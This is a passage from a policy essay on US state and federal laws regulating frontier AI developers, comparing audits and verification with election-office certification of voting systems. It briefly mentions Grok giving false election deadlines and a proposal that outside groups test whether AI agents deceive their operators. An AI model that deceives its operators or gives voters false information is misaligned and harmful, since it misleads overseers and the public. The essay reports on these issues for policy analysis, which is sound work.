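States have begun to regulate the companies that build the most powerful models. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, and a law Illinois passed in 2026 take a similar approach. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that Illinois was the only one of the three to require outside audits. Virginia has a law about outside verifiers, but it imposes no requirements.

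These laws show that decentralized government can bind developers. A company that wants customers in California has to comply wherever its engineers work, and once it publishes its safety plan for one state, all the others can read it. But the laws give election offices no role in regulating developers. Attorneys general enforce the California and New York laws, as they do many election deepfake laws.

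The three states rely mainly on what companies disclose about themselves, and Illinois adds auditors. This approach is much weaker than voting-system certification, where a laboratory examines the product before anyone can use it. A state could in principle require the same of AI models. But it would need testers with rare skills, and companies would face different tests in each state, which is the strongest argument for doing the testing nationally.

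### Federal testing and outside verifiers

In June 2026 two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on developing AI models for three years but left laws on using those models in place, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A question-and-answer document from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) listed part of California's SB 942, which requires large AI companies to mark AI-generated images, audio and video, among the rules the draft would override. NIST would have written voluntary standards instead. This mattered to election offices because hidden marks are one of the few ways to identify a fake image of ballot fraud. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but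 opposed passing it, and wanted narrower limits on state laws and somewhat stronger federal powers.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license independent verification organizations. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would have to hire one of these organizations. The verifier would assess the company continuously and could see unredacted records at any time, much as resident examiners do inside large banks.

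The Secretary of Commerce could also restrict or suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that the five officials who wrote to Musk did not have. A first order would last up to 45 days and could come without notice in an emergency. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary would need new findings to renew it. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

But the bill would have done nothing about Grok's false deadlines, and probably little about an attack on election offices. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Someone could use a model to corrupt the voter rolls of a closely divided state without hurting anyone or destroying much property. The bill also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Under Secretary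 could raise that threshold, but the summary doesn't mention a power to lower it if smaller models became dangerous.

The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, including the California, New York and Illinois laws. It would not override general laws, rules on how people use AI, or states' own purchasing rules, so most election deepfake laws would probably survive. State attorneys general could receive the federal reports and enforce some penalties. This would keep some enforcement with the states while moving testing to specialists, which is broadly consistent with Ostrom's police research.

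The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte said a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticized the bill for overriding state safeguards and giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Companies should not have to pass 50 different tests, but the EAC's experience is a reason to keep state laws in force until a federal agency has shown that it can do the work.

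Senators were working on other versions. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed that NIST set safety standards, that the government and outside groups test models continuously, and that independent audits confirm compliance (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). An aide suggested that national security experts could test whether models might help with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside groups could test whether AI agents deceive their operators.

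Cantwell's plan resembles voting-system certification in using NIST standards and outside testers, but compliance would be mandatory. It had no legislative text by October, and its penalties were still undecided.

### Have people overlooked election offices?

Election offices got plenty of attention on AI in 2024. CISA and the Brennan Center wrote guides for them, OpenAI and Microsoft sent people to Arizona's exercise, and CNN asked officials in all 50 states about deepfakes. Senators heard from the secretaries of state of Michigan and New Hampshire, and the Munich accord specifically covered fakes of election officials. Martin and Fernández Gibaja describe election administration as overlooked, but neither complaint is mainly about AI. Fernández Gibaja calls electoral authorities an "often-hidden engine", and Martin calls the chief election official "possibly the most influential public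 official that nobody can name" and finds the job relatively little discussed in legal scholarship.

Most of that attention went to secretaries of state and closely contested states. Small local offices are easier to overlook. For example, OpenAI's 2026 offer of cyber-defense tools did not include them.

People designing rules for advanced AI also make little visible use of what election offices have learned. The summary of the FRONTIER Act gives a role to state attorneys general but none to election officials, even though election officials have worked with licensed laboratories, voluntary federal standards and state approval for more than 20 years. Cantwell's framework would have the federal government help states and localities defend critical infrastructure against AI-powered attacks. That help should cover election systems, which have been classed as critical infrastructure since 2017,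 and would restore some of the support that election offices lost in 2025.
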